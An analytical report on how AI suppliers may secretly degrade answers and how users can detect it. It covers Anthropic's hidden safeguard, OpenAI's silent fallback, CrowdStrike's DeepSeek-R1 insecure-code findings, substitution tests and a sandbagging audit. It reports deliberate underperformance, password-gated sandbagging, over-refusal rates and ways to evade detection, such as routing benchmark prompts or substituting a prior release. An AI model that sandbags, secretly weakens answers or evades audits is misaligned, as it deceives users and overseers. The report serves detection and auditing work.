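Nathan Lambert, who develops open models, made this case in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. He called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him "categorically misaligned AI" and wrote that he could no longer trust it for his own work. He also asked why Anthropic hadn't used a classifier and an open fallback, as it did for hacking and biology. The difference made him suspect the company was protecting its market position.

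Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI disputed the safety reasoning. He argued that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research, so the frontier would keep advancing while the imbalance of power grew. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it would strengthen the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolies.

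Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, suggested that people using AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease would get worse help too. That seems to go beyond what Anthropic described, since the safeguard targeted work on frontier language models. But his concern is valid for requests that triggered the safeguard by mistake. A cancer researcher would have received a worse answer without being told and would have had no reason to complain, so Anthropic would have had trouble finding its own errors.

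Anthropic gave in on 10 June. A spokesperson apologised and told Fortune, "We made the wrong tradeoff." The company kept the restriction, but from that week flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as hacking requests already did. It warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the new classifiers.

Anthropic revised the system card on 11 June. Its list of changes mentions an "initial version" of the safeguard, but not that the company had hidden it from users. Lambert praised the quick change but wrote that it did not fully repair the broken trust.

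The safeguard served Anthropic's own stated aims, and there is no evidence that a government asked for it. After the backlash, the company added a national-security argument that was not in the original passage. Its spokesperson said that the United States and its allies "hold an edge in frontier chips" and the software that runs them, and that the safeguards kept Claude from eroding that edge (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*).

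The case only partly counts as strategic degradation, because Anthropic had disclosed the practice publicly but didn't tell users when it affected them. But it shows that a leading developer considered hidden degradation practical enough to use in a product with a wide audience. A supplier that runs a model in its own cloud could use the same methods against one customer. That would be harder with the Department of War's copies of Claude, which Anthropic can't change after delivery.

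The public learned about the safeguard from Anthropic's own system card. Goldman traces the backlash to one paragraph in the 319-page document and doesn't mention anyone who had caught a weakened answer. If Anthropic had left that paragraph out, the affected developers would have needed a reason to look for the problem, then statistical tests to tell a deliberately poor answer from an ordinary mistake.

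### OpenAI's switch to an older model

Users sometimes notice a change themselves. Goldman recounts that earlier in 2026, developers complained that Anthropic had quietly changed its coding tool, Claude Code, and made it perform worse. In February, some users of OpenAI's coding models noticed that a different model was answering them.

OpenAI published its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* on 5 February 2026. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model the company treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability, which calls for extra safeguards under its safety framework. OpenAI announced on a public help page that suspicious requests would fall back to GPT-5.2, and warned that this might also affect legitimate work.

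The policy was therefore public, but at first most users got no notice when it affected them. OpenAI promised to add notices to all its programs within days. Until then, people who used the app or the standard version of Codex's command-line program had to check their logs to see which model had answered.

On 12 February, a paying customer had been using GPT-5.3-Codex since morning when it suddenly became much slower and had a "very different feeling", according to the customer's post on the technology forum Hacker News, *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026). The customer turned on detailed logging and found GPT-5.2 named as the model. A later comment reports that the switch happened again, even though the user had completed OpenAI's identity check for cyber work.

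Some of these switches affected whole accounts. OpenAI acknowledged using account-level checks and planned to replace most of them with checks on individual requests. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, writes that repeated flags could cause all of a user's requests to be rerouted, including harmless ones, and that users had documented dozens of false positives. When he wrote at the end of April, the notice appeared in both the command-line program and the app.

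OpenAI's users got a weaker model's best answer, and the log named that model. Under Anthropic's original safeguard, the same model would have answered, so a log that recorded only the model's name would not have revealed the safeguard. OpenAI had announced its policy but was slow to build a notice for it, which is a failure of transparency but much less serious than designing a safeguard to be invisible.

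### Insecure code from DeepSeek-R1

The best-known model suspected of having a flaw that serves a state is DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. The American security firm CrowdStrike found that the model wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned subjects sensitive to the Chinese government. The Washington Post reported early results in September 2025, and CrowdStrike published its own account, *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, that November.

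CrowdStrike wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography, and varied one line of the model's instructions. The plain version told the model that it was a helpful assistant that generates code. Other versions added a purpose, place or group that was irrelevant to the tasks, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". CrowdStrike sent every task five times with each of the 121 versions, for 30,250 prompts per model. It ran the downloaded weights directly, so filters on DeepSeek's app or online service could not affect the results.

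Another AI model scored the security of each answer from 1 to 5. A CrowdStrike employee also scored 85 of the answers, and judged against those scores, the AI identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy. If it made mistakes equally often with and without the sensitive words, they would tend to hide a real difference rather than create a false one, but CrowdStrike didn't publish separate accuracy figures for the two cases.

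Without any added details, DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) reports a rate of 16% for a Western open-source model. When the instructions said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, DeepSeek-R1's rate rose to 27.2%, which CrowdStrike describes as an increase of almost 50%.

That comparison changes two things at once, the industrial control system and Tibet. The Post's earlier figures, relayed in Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors*, help to separate them:

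| Details in the instructions | Answers with security flaws |
|---|---|
| None | 19% |
| Industrial control system | 22.8% |
| Industrial control system in Tibet | 27.2% |
| Industrial control system run by the Islamic State | 42.1% |

If the two sets of figures come from the same runs, the industrial control system accounts for nearly half of the increase, and Tibet adds only 4.4 points. Each variant received 250 prompts, so 4.4 points is about 11 answers. If the answers are independent, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

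CrowdStrike's wider claim, which is stronger than this example, is that mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs (a mostly Muslim people in western China) and Falun Gong (a spiritual movement banned in China) led to significantly less secure code. CrowdStrike presumably combined many variants to reach that result but did not publish the combined rates. Uren suspects that it picked the worst cases, and points out that readers can't see the results for Taiwan, Hong Kong or other uses in Tibet.

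In a follow-up test, CrowdStrike asked for a complete website for a Uyghur community. DeepSeek-R1 built one with a sign-up form and an administrator's panel, but with no working login check, so anyone could open the panel and see users' data. CrowdStrike repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. In 35% of the attempts, the model protected passwords badly or not at all. When CrowdStrike asked for a football fan club's website, the flaws were milder. However, the Uyghur prompt combined many sensitive details, and CrowdStrike does not say how many attempts it made.

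DeepSeek-R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always complied. In some of these cases, the model wrote a full plan for the task in its reasoning and then refused. CrowdStrike was running the weights without any outside filter, so it concluded that the refusals came from the model itself.

### A failed replication

At least one attempt to reproduce the coding result has failed. *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a post by gersonkroiz on the forum LessWrong, describes four tests from a project in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The first followed CrowdStrike's method with 20 tasks, two of the sensitive phrases and a neutral control. The second replaced the five-point score with a yes-or-no question about a particular flaw. The third gave the model general programming problems.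 The fourth used 282 samples from an existing security benchmark and checked the code with an automated scanner instead of an AI judge.

None of the tests showed a noticeable difference. In the third test, the model solved the problems normally even when the prompt was openly hostile to the Chinese Communist Party. It refused only when the prompt linked the user's company to a "Falun Gong terrorist group". This result is hard to reconcile with CrowdStrike's 45% refusal rate, although the prompts differed.

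This is fairly weak evidence against the original finding. The first test had only 100 answers for each phrase, and a test of that size would miss a rise from 19% to 27% about three times in four. The judge also rated about 85% of the control answers as vulnerable, so the sensitive phrases could not have raised the rate much. gersonkroiz acknowledges having no security background and notes that CrowdStrike left out many details of its design. The effect may well be real, but its size is still uncertain.

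### Why a pattern that suits a state doesn't prove an order

Some readers took the study as evidence of Chinese government hostility. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, linked it to "the growing combined threats of adversarial influence and cyber espionage". Uren quotes the Republican congressman Darin LaHood as saying it showed the Chinese Communist Party "will use any tool at its disposal" against American security.

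CrowdStrike itself was much more careful. It wrote that it lacked the information to determine the cause, and thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model specifically to produce insecure code. Even if the pattern is real, it could have come about in several ways:

- The government told DeepSeek to sabotage code for certain groups.
- DeepSeek trained the model to follow Chinese censorship rules, and the insecure code is an accidental side effect.
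- The training data contained worse code from places like Tibet.
- The model inferred, without any instruction, that people it had learned to regard as rebels should get worse code.

CrowdStrike thought it plausible that the flaw was a side effect of training. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", so DeepSeek may have trained its model to treat some groups as bad. The model might then behave badly when a prompt names those groups, even in an unrelated coding task. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for cases where training on one narrow subject causes harmful behaviour elsewhere. If that happened here, China's censorship laws would have contributed to the flaw without the state ordering it or even knowing about it.

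The study's details give some support to an innocent explanation. The highest published rate was for the Islamic State, which governments worldwide oppose. This fits a model that writes worse code for anyone it associates with something bad. In CrowdStrike's example of a payment program for a Tibetan financial institution, part of the flawed code wasn't valid in its programming language, so it would have been little use to a spy. And a government that wanted Falun Gong to run insecure software would have little reason to make the model refuse nearly half of the group's requests.

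None of this rules out an order. A website with an open administrator's panel would be very useful to an intelligence service, and states have secretly weakened commercial encryption products before. When the Post's report appeared, Helen Toner of Georgetown University said people had worried about this kind of sabotage "largely without evidence". Tom's Hardware reported in *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* that DeepSeek had not responded to the Post's questions.

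Irrelevant details could also distract a model, but there is some evidence against this as a general explanation. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) tested how descriptions of a user affect the code from two Western models. In one model's code, a scanner found between 34 and 71 security issues for each type of user, compared with 48 for a neutral prompt. Neither model showed a systematic pattern. The descriptions were demographic, so the study doesn't show how those models would treat a banned political group.

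National leanings are common in models from many countries. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) compared how seven models chose between countries in paired scenarios before and after post-training, the later stage in which developers shape a model's behaviour. Six of the seven shifted in the direction associated with their developer's country or region. Developers can evidently give a model such a leaning without anyone proving, or even alleging, a government order, though a preference between countries is very different from insecure code.

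It also matters which copy of a model produced an answer. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) asked DeepSeek-R1 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China and found that its answers differed from those of comparison models. The paper found no such difference in the version hosted by Amazon's cloud service. On sensitive American subjects, the two versions were nearly indistinguishable. A host can apparently change or remove a political leaning, so the original developer isn't necessarily responsible for a bad answer from a hosted model.

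The Fable 5 case shows that asking only who benefits can mislead. Anthropic said its safeguard helped protect an American advantage in chips, so someone could have inferred that the US government was behind it. Yet the Department of War was treating Anthropic as a security risk at the time. To establish that a state ordered a flaw, an investigator would need evidence of the order, such as an instruction to the developer, or of how the flaw got into the model, such as training examples with deliberate errors.

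### Moonshot's announced cut

A developer can also openly make a model worse at something, as the Chinese company Moonshot did in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed cyber-related data from both the training text and the practice environments where the model learns by trial and error, while trying to preserve general coding skill. The company said it wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

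Moonshot also published how much this decision reduced the model's performance. On its test of finding and exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of tasks, while a similar version without the cuts solved 90.5%, so the cuts doubled the failure rate. The released model still did far better than its predecessor, Kimi K3, which solved 33.3%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives Moonshot's score for a rival open model, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, as 85.7%, which means the cuts put Kimi behind a model it would otherwise have beaten.

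This reduction could also serve a state's interests. A week earlier, China had proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of AI tools that discover vulnerabilities. There is no evidence that Moonshot acted on an order, and its explanation is reasonable, because a developer can't recall open weights.

Every user gets the same weakened model, and a security team can read the scores before deciding whether to use it. Because the weights are public, outsiders can also test the released version. Only Moonshot can repeat the comparison with the unfiltered version, so it is harder for outsiders to check how much skill the model lost than how much it still has.

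## How can a user tell a refusal from a deliberately worse answer?

A single bad answer rarely reveals its own cause. An analyst who asks about a suspicious program and gets three vague sentences back could have run into a safeguard, a hidden instruction, a weak model or a damaged upload. The causes are easier to tell apart if the analyst asks again, changing one thing at a time, because each predicts a different pattern:

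| Cause | What the user sees | When it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Principled refusal | An open refusal, or a notice of fallback | Whenever a published rule applies, for everybody it covers |
| Over-refusal | An open refusal of something the rules allow | With certain words or formats; rewording often helps |
| Strategic degradation | What looks like an honest attempt, only worse | For certain users, purposes or subjects, even when the task is the same |
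| Sandbagging | Also what looks like an honest attempt | On certain kinds of task, or when something suggests a test, though the model can do equally hard work elsewhere |
| Lack of ability | An honest attempt that fails | For everyone, however they word it, and more often on harder tasks |
| Fault in the service | Errors, cut-off answers or an unexpected model name in the log | At certain times, until somebody fixes it |

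The first checks are easy. The analyst can look for a notice, read the log to see which model answered, resend the request the next day, reword it, and ask a colleague with a different kind of account to send it.

Rewording the request is worth trying early because some models react to single words. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) examined models given extra training to resist malicious instructions hidden in the text they read. One refused about 70% of harmless samples containing words like "ignore" or "override", including a manual's advice on how to ignore whitespace when comparing files. Another mostly accepted such words in ordinary text but refused 45% to 65% of the harmless samples that also used security terms. A security analyst would get far more refusals from the second model than a colleague in accounting, even though nobody intended to treat them differently.

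Partial answers are harder to classify. *Measuring Refusal Quality Without Rewarding Blanket Refusals* describes OpenAI's "safe-completion" training, which rewards a model for giving whatever help is safe instead of just accepting or refusing a request. A model trained this way may explain in general terms what a malicious program does but omit the details. That is a legitimate guardrail if the answer mentions the omission or a published rule covers it. Otherwise, the user can't easily tell the answer from one that a supplier has secretly made worse.

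A user can't learn much by asking the model what happened. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, asked models for technical details about themselves, such as their size, and got reliable answers less than 5% of the time. They also got models to claim to be Meta's Llama by adding one line to the system prompt. If a supplier has altered a model's instructions or internal activity, the model may have no accurate information about the change, and the supplier could have instructed it not to reveal it.

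### Paired prompts

If the analyst suspects that the answers depend on who is asking, the best test available from outside is to send the same task twice, changing only the suspected trigger. For example, one prompt could ask for a login page for a hospital in Norway and the other for a hospital in Taiwan. The analyst would do this for many tasks, send the prompts in random order, each in a new conversation, and have someone grade the answers without knowing which version of the prompt produced them.

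Each part of this design rules out an innocent explanation for a worse answer. *Lost in Translation* (2026) found that replies tend to mirror some qualities of the prompt, such as its organisation and vocabulary, so the rest of the wording has to stay the same. If the tester writes the Taiwanese version more clumsily, the answer may be worse for that reason alone.

It's also better to compare "a hospital in Taiwan" with a hospital in another country than with no description at all. Any extra detail can affect an answer, as mentioning an industrial control system did in CrowdStrike's tests of DeepSeek-R1.

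Sending the prompts in random order keeps changes in the service from skewing the comparison. If the tester sends every Norwegian prompt on Monday and every Taiwanese one on Tuesday, an update on Monday night will look like discrimination against Taiwan.

Before blind grading, somebody has to remove phrases like "your hospital in Taiwan" that could reveal which version the grader is reading. If the grader is an AI model, it shouldn't come from the supplier under suspicion. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) had models score answers to users' security questions, and found that GPT and Gemini each gave their own answers the highest average scores. In a paired test, that favouritism would probably raise both versions' scores about equally. The greater danger is that a grader from that supplier has the same hidden bias as the model it is grading, and misses the same flaws for the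 same customers.

The grader should also classify each answer. *Measuring Refusal Quality* suggests categories including full refusals, limited answers, requests for clarification and ordinary answers. A trigger that produces more open refusals needs a different explanation from one that produces more broken code. The essay also recommends recording the model version, the date, the system prompt and how the tester accessed the model, because others need these details to repeat the test.

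Even a well-run test can find a difference that nobody planned. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes earlier research in which GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B answered multiple-choice questions less accurately when a short biography described the user as less educated, less fluent in English or from outside the United States. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) tested two open-weight models in five uses, including medical advice and eligibility for government benefits, and found that the user's identity affected the answers in all five. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026), models gave career advice to every group, but their tone and how much they hedged varied with the user's identity.

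If a model's answers get worse when the user's identity changes, the model may be degrading them strategically, or it may have an ordinary bias from training. Comparing more groups helps to separate the two. If the model writes worse code for users in Taiwan, Peru and Ghana than for users in the United States, a general bias against foreign users is more likely. If only users in Taiwan get worse code, there is stronger evidence of something specific to Taiwan, though it could still be an accident of training.

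### How many trials it takes

Models give different answers to the same prompt, so a tester needs enough trials to tell a real difference from luck. The usual formula for the number of trials in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting a real one.

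Suppose a model fails 20% of tasks without the trigger and 28% with it. The formula gives 7.84 × 0.3616 ÷ 0.0064, or about 443, and a slightly more careful version gives 446. The tester therefore needs about 450 trials in each group, or 900 in all. The number rises quickly as the gap shrinks:

| Failure rate without the trigger | Failure rate with it | Trials needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | about 80 |
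| 20% | 28% | about 450 |
| 20% | 24% | about 1,700 |

With groups of 250, the size CrowdStrike used, a tester comparing two versions would detect a rise from 20% to 28% only about 55% of the time.

These figures assume perfect grading. If the grader misclassifies 9% of good answers and 9% of bad ones, the tester will measure true rates of 20% and 28% as about 25% and 32%. The gap shrinks to 6.6 points, and the tester needs about 740 trials per group instead of 450.

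Pairing wins some of this back, because it removes the differences in difficulty between tasks. Imagine 450 tasks, each sent both ways:

| | Succeeds with the trigger | Fails with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds without the trigger | 294 | 66 |
| Fails without the trigger | 30 | 60 |

The failure rates are again 20% and 28%. The 354 tasks with the same result with and without the trigger can't show whether it raises or lowers the failure rate, so the tester looks at the other 96. If the trigger made no difference, they should split roughly 48 to 48. They actually split 66 to 30, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about three times in 10,000.

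Testing many triggers at once can also produce false positives. If none of CrowdStrike's 120 altered versions had any effect, and an investigator compared each with the plain version at the 5% level, about six would look significant by chance. To guard against this, the investigator can use one batch of tasks to find suspicious triggers and a new batch to check them.

Random sampling works very badly when a supplier degrades only a few answers. At the 0.03% that Anthropic estimated for Fable 5's hidden safeguard, the chance that n random requests include at least one affected request is:

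1 − (1 − 0.0003)ⁿ

The chance of capturing at least one affected answer reaches 95% at about 10,000 requests, but the tester still has to recognise it. A sample that size would contain about three affected answers on average. If the model ordinarily fails 20% of the time, the sample would also contain about 2,000 ordinary failures, give or take 40, so three more would go unnoticed.

A good guess about the target helps far more than a larger sample. If the tester correctly suspects that the safeguard applies to AI chip design, and most chip-design prompts trigger it, a few dozen pairs might be enough to reveal a large drop in quality.

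### Is the service running the model it names?

A supplier could also make answers worse by quietly using a different model. Researchers have developed statistical tests that can detect this, mostly to catch hosting companies that advertise an expensive model and run a cheaper one.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare answers from a service with answers from a trusted copy of the model. They send both the same prompts, such as 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles for the model to continue, and collect about ten answers to each. Then they line up pairs of answers and count the positions at which the text is identical. The test combines three averages:

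difference = similarity within the trusted answers + similarity within the service's answers − 2 × similarity between the two sets

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two answers from the trusted copy match at 12 positions on average, and so do two answers from the service. If an answer from the trusted copy and one from the service also match at 12 on average, the result is 12 + 12 − (2 × 12) = 0, and the service appears to run the same model. If they match at only 9, the result is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. To check whether chance could produce a 6, the tester shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and recalculates the result each time.

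In trials with models the researchers had deliberately altered, the test typically caught the change 77.4% of the time. The alterations included quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory and money. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights, and each audit cost less than a dollar. One author co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed. The paper discloses this, and the team released its code and data so that others can check the work.

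The test also detected a change in a Llama model's continuations of Wikipedia text more than half the time after the model was briefly trained on computer code. So if a supplier retrains a whole model to loosen its guardrails for one client, the change may show up in answers on unrelated subjects. An investigator would need access to both the original and retrained versions to detect it.

Smaller changes are harder to find, such as those from the parameter-efficient fine-tuning that Anthropic listed for its hidden safeguard. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) found that one training step on a small model changed the weights about 3,000 times less with the most common form of such fine-tuning than with ordinary retraining.

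Before a model writes each word or piece of a word, it calculates a probability for every possible next piece, and some services return the highest probabilities along with the text. For their own test, Chauvin and colleagues sent each service the single letter "x" every hour and recorded those probabilities. In laboratory trials, this method could detect a single step of ordinary retraining. At one model's prices, it would cost 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test.

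Over more than four months, the researchers monitored 189 services and found 37 suspected changes that the providers had not disclosed. Of four providers they had asked about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of those two said it made changes regularly. The method can't tell a change of model from a change of hardware, and only 23% of the services reachable through one large marketplace returned the probabilities it needs. According to a list by Cai and colleagues, Anthropic's service did not return them in March 2025.

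When a service returns only text, the tester can choose prompts that are especially sensitive to changes in the model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) looks for inputs where two possible next pieces of text are almost equally likely, because even a tiny change in the model can alter which one it writes.

A provider can make substitution harder to detect by using a different model for only some requests. Cai and colleagues found that Gao and colleagues' test did no better than chance when a provider used a quantised model for 20% of requests. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes comparing each answer from the service with many answers from a trusted copy of the model. According to *DiFR* (2025), the typical number is 100. If the models are the same, the service's answers should rank high, low and in the middle of the copy's answers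 equally often.

Newer tests handle partial substitution better. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calculates how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it, adjusts for settings that shift all the answers together, such as how much randomness the provider allows, and then counts the answers that are still very surprising. In 13 of the 16 combinations of model and settings the researchers tried, 200 requests gave them at least a 69% chance of catching a provider that used another model for 10% of those requests. On short answers, the two older tests never caught 10% substitution once the researchers had adjusted them to tolerate the same variations from honest providers.

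Even so, one substitute was very hard to detect. When the developer's own platform supplied the previous release of a Qwen model, *API-TAIL* detected it at most 7% of the time on long answers, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers substituted. Using the previous release could therefore be a good way for a supplier to degrade its service discreetly.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) describes a test that asks a service for random digits or strings. The test works because models are bad at producing random output, and each model's output is skewed differently. When 30% of requests were rerouted to a model whose output was different enough, the test detected the substitution 85% of the time on average. It could also estimate the share of rerouted requests to within four percentage points if the researchers already had samples from the substitute.

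### Why a mismatch isn't proof of cheating

Honest services fail these tests too. Zhang, Zhang and Qin found detectable differences in 14 of 15 pairs of providers that offered the same model. They attribute these to quantisation and to differences in the low-level code that runs the model. *API-TAIL* flagged one service in 79% to 99% of audits, although the provider openly documents that it adds its own system prompt. When the researchers left some common settings out of their list of honest variations, the test flagged the Qwen developer's own service 27% of the time.

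In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied unofficial resellers of models like GPT-5 and Gemini. Eleven of the 24 services they tested failed an identity check. On a medical exam, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google and about 37% through the resellers. A gap that large is hard to excuse, but the researchers write that a mismatch between the advertised model and the evidence "does not establish operator intent".

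These methods are most useful for open-weight models, because anyone can run a trusted copy for comparison. Outsiders don't have the weights of Claude or GPT, so they can only compare the model's answers with those it gives at another time or through another account or host.

A model can also pass an identity test and still give worse answers on some subjects. If a supplier weakens only answers about chip design, the model's continuations of Wikipedia articles will look normal. The tester has to use prompts on the suspected subject, which again requires a good guess about what was weakened.

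### Where testing from outside fails

CrowdStrike could guess the triggers because the Chinese government's political sensitivities are well known. The company wrote that these biases were, to some extent, "easy to anticipate and thus prove". But a trigger could also be the name of a software library, a project code or a date.

If an investigator lists 1,000 possible triggers, testing each one with 450 trials takes 450,000 answers, and at the 5% level about 50 harmless ones will look suspicious by chance. If the trigger is a combination of two items from the list, there are 499,500 combinations, and testing them all takes about 225 million answers. Some of the money for that many tests would be better spent on getting access to the weights.

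The trigger might also be the account. A supplier can easily tell the defence ministry's account from that of an ordinary user who types "I work for the defence ministry", so only the ministry can run this test. It would send the same prompts from its own account and from one that doesn't carry its name.

Comparing answers from two accounts works only if both can reach the same model. The public can't query Claude Gov, and its government customers have no ordinary version to use as a control. An agency can keep a private set of tasks and repeat them with each new version, which would reveal a sudden drop in quality. But if the first version was already flawed, every later version would seem normal by comparison. The agency can also try the tasks on another company's model. A better result would show that the work is possible, but the first model may just be less capable.

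A provider could also detect well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the advertised model, while a cheaper one handles everything else, as Cai and colleagues describe. Zhang, Zhang and Qin cite research in which a weaker model, after extra training, passed as another in identity tests. Cai and colleagues concluded in 2025 that no software method would reliably catch a determined provider in every case. *API-TAIL* and similar methods have since improved the odds of detection, but none solves the problem.

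An agency's best defence is to build its tests from real work requests. In a random half of them, it could replace the name of the country or project with a neutral one. A service would find it hard to treat those requests as a test, because staff actually need the answers. Chauvin and colleagues point out that a provider that gives monitoring requests special treatment also risks creating inconsistencies elsewhere, and that getting caught would damage its reputation more than an undisclosed update would.

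### What a difference says about motive

If the tester finds a real difference, the chance that somebody caused it on purpose depends on how often innocent causes produce the same result. Evidence from hosting services and studies of user identity suggests that they often do.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Imagine 1,000 customers, 10 of whom are getting deliberately worse answers from their supplier. A test finds a difference for 9 of those 10. It also finds one for 30% of the other 990 customers, or 297 people, because of biases from training, changes to the service and so on. In all, 306 customers have a worrying result, and only 9 of them are victims of deliberate degradation. Bayes' rule expresses the same calculation as a formula:

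P(deliberate | difference) = (0.9 × 0.01) ÷ (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.99) ≈ 3%

The test result raises the probability from 1% to about 3%, which may justify a closer look but is far too low to support an accusation.

Differences that pass a stricter test are much more likely to be deliberate. Suppose the tester counts only differences that recur on new tasks, persist after rewording, and affect one customer but none of the comparison groups. This might catch only 6 of the 10 deliberate cases, but it might also reduce the innocent ones from 297 to 20. The probability that each remaining difference is deliberate is then 6 in 26, or 23%.

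That still doesn't implicate a government, because Anthropic deliberately weakened some of Fable 5's answers for its own reasons. If states caused one in five deliberate cases, the chance that a state caused this result would be under 5%.

The result also depends on how many customers are assumed to be getting deliberately worse answers. If 200 of the 1,000 were, the first, looser test would find a difference for 180 of them and for 240 of the other 800. The probability that a customer for whom the test found a difference was getting deliberately worse answers would then be 43% instead of 3%. Two people who trust a supplier to different degrees can therefore draw very different conclusions from the same test without either making a mistake.

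In the looser test, a difference appears 90% of the time with deliberate degradation and 30% of the time without it, so finding one triples the odds of deliberate degradation. Someone who starts out thinking deliberate degradation is 1% likely needs evidence about 100 times as likely with it as without it to reach 50%. Behavioural tests will rarely be that strong, because they would be only if innocent causes almost never produced the same pattern. A written order to give one customer worse answers could easily be that strong, because honest suppliers have no reason to write one.

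## What can be found with access to the model itself?

An agency that holds a model's weights can check exactly which model it received, train a copy further to see what else it can do, and record the model's internal activity while it runs, so it doesn't have to infer everything from the model's answers. But a customer that runs a model on its own network may still lack permission to open the file containing the weights.

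### Proving which model arrived

A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that a standard program calculates from a file. Changing one of a model's billions of weights produces a completely different code, and cryptographers design the method so that nobody can feasibly build a second file with the same code. If an independent tester records the fingerprint of the version it evaluated, an agency can calculate the fingerprint of its own copy and compare the two. A match means the weights are identical, so the supplier can't have swapped or retrained the model since the evaluation.

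If the model runs on the supplier's computers, the agency needs proof from secure hardware instead. Some processors can calculate a fingerprint of the software and weights they load, then sign it with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The agency checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the fingerprint with the one from the evaluation. This gives much stronger evidence of which model is running than statistical tests through the service. But the agency has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the proof covers only the machine that signed it. The supplier could still send some requests to another machine, unless each answer came with its own proof.

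None of this proves that the model behaves well. If the evaluated version had a hidden trigger that the testers missed, an identical copy has it too.

A fingerprint of the weights also doesn't cover the guardrails around them. Anthropic gave Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the same weights, so their fingerprints would match whatever guardrails each had. To detect a change in the guardrails, the agency would need fingerprints of the classifiers, the system prompt and any small add-on weights. A mismatch can also be innocent, because quantisation changes the fingerprint.

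Model files can also contain malicious code. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends ordinary malware scanning as the first defence against it. A flaw in the weights is harder to find because it is part of what the model has learned, not separate code that a scanner could recognise.

### Looking for hidden ability

Testers can look for ability that a model isn't showing by comparing it with a helpful-only version, which has no trained refusals. They can also train a copy of the model a little further on the task itself. If the copy's score jumps after a single worked example, the model may have had the ability all along, because one example can't teach it a whole subject.

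The UK AI Security Institute and its partners tried out these methods in a contest. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, describe how one team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform unless the prompt contained a kind of password. A second team had 160 hours of work to identify the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and measuring internal activity. It then got 80 more hours and permission to train the models. These were its estimates of the probability that each model was sandbagging:

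| Model | What it really was | Before training the models | After training some of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on many kinds of task | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking challenges only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign small model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

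The team classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Guessing by coin toss would get one or none right about 19% of the time, so the methods may have been no worse than guessing, but neither score suggests they were better. The rules rewarded extreme estimates, so the percentages probably exaggerate the team's confidence.

The first phase failed mostly because the team relied on transcripts and prompting. Cedar had learned to imitate a real, weaker model, so its mistakes looked natural, and the team said it was "confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". An AI agent helping to read the transcripts became suspicious of Baobab partly because it scored 49.9% on a science test, which seemed too close to half to be an accident. Yew was a copy of the small model the team used as its trusted reference, with extra layers that did nothing.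 The team expected a model of Yew's apparent size to do better, so it mistook ordinary weakness for sabotage. An agency that expects too much of a new model could easily make the same mistake.

Internal measurements worked somewhat better. The team used probes, small programs trained to recognise a pattern in a model's internal activity, in this case the difference between honest and dishonest statements. The probes correctly pointed to Cedar on many tests, but they also reacted to Baobab's double negatives, and the team didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

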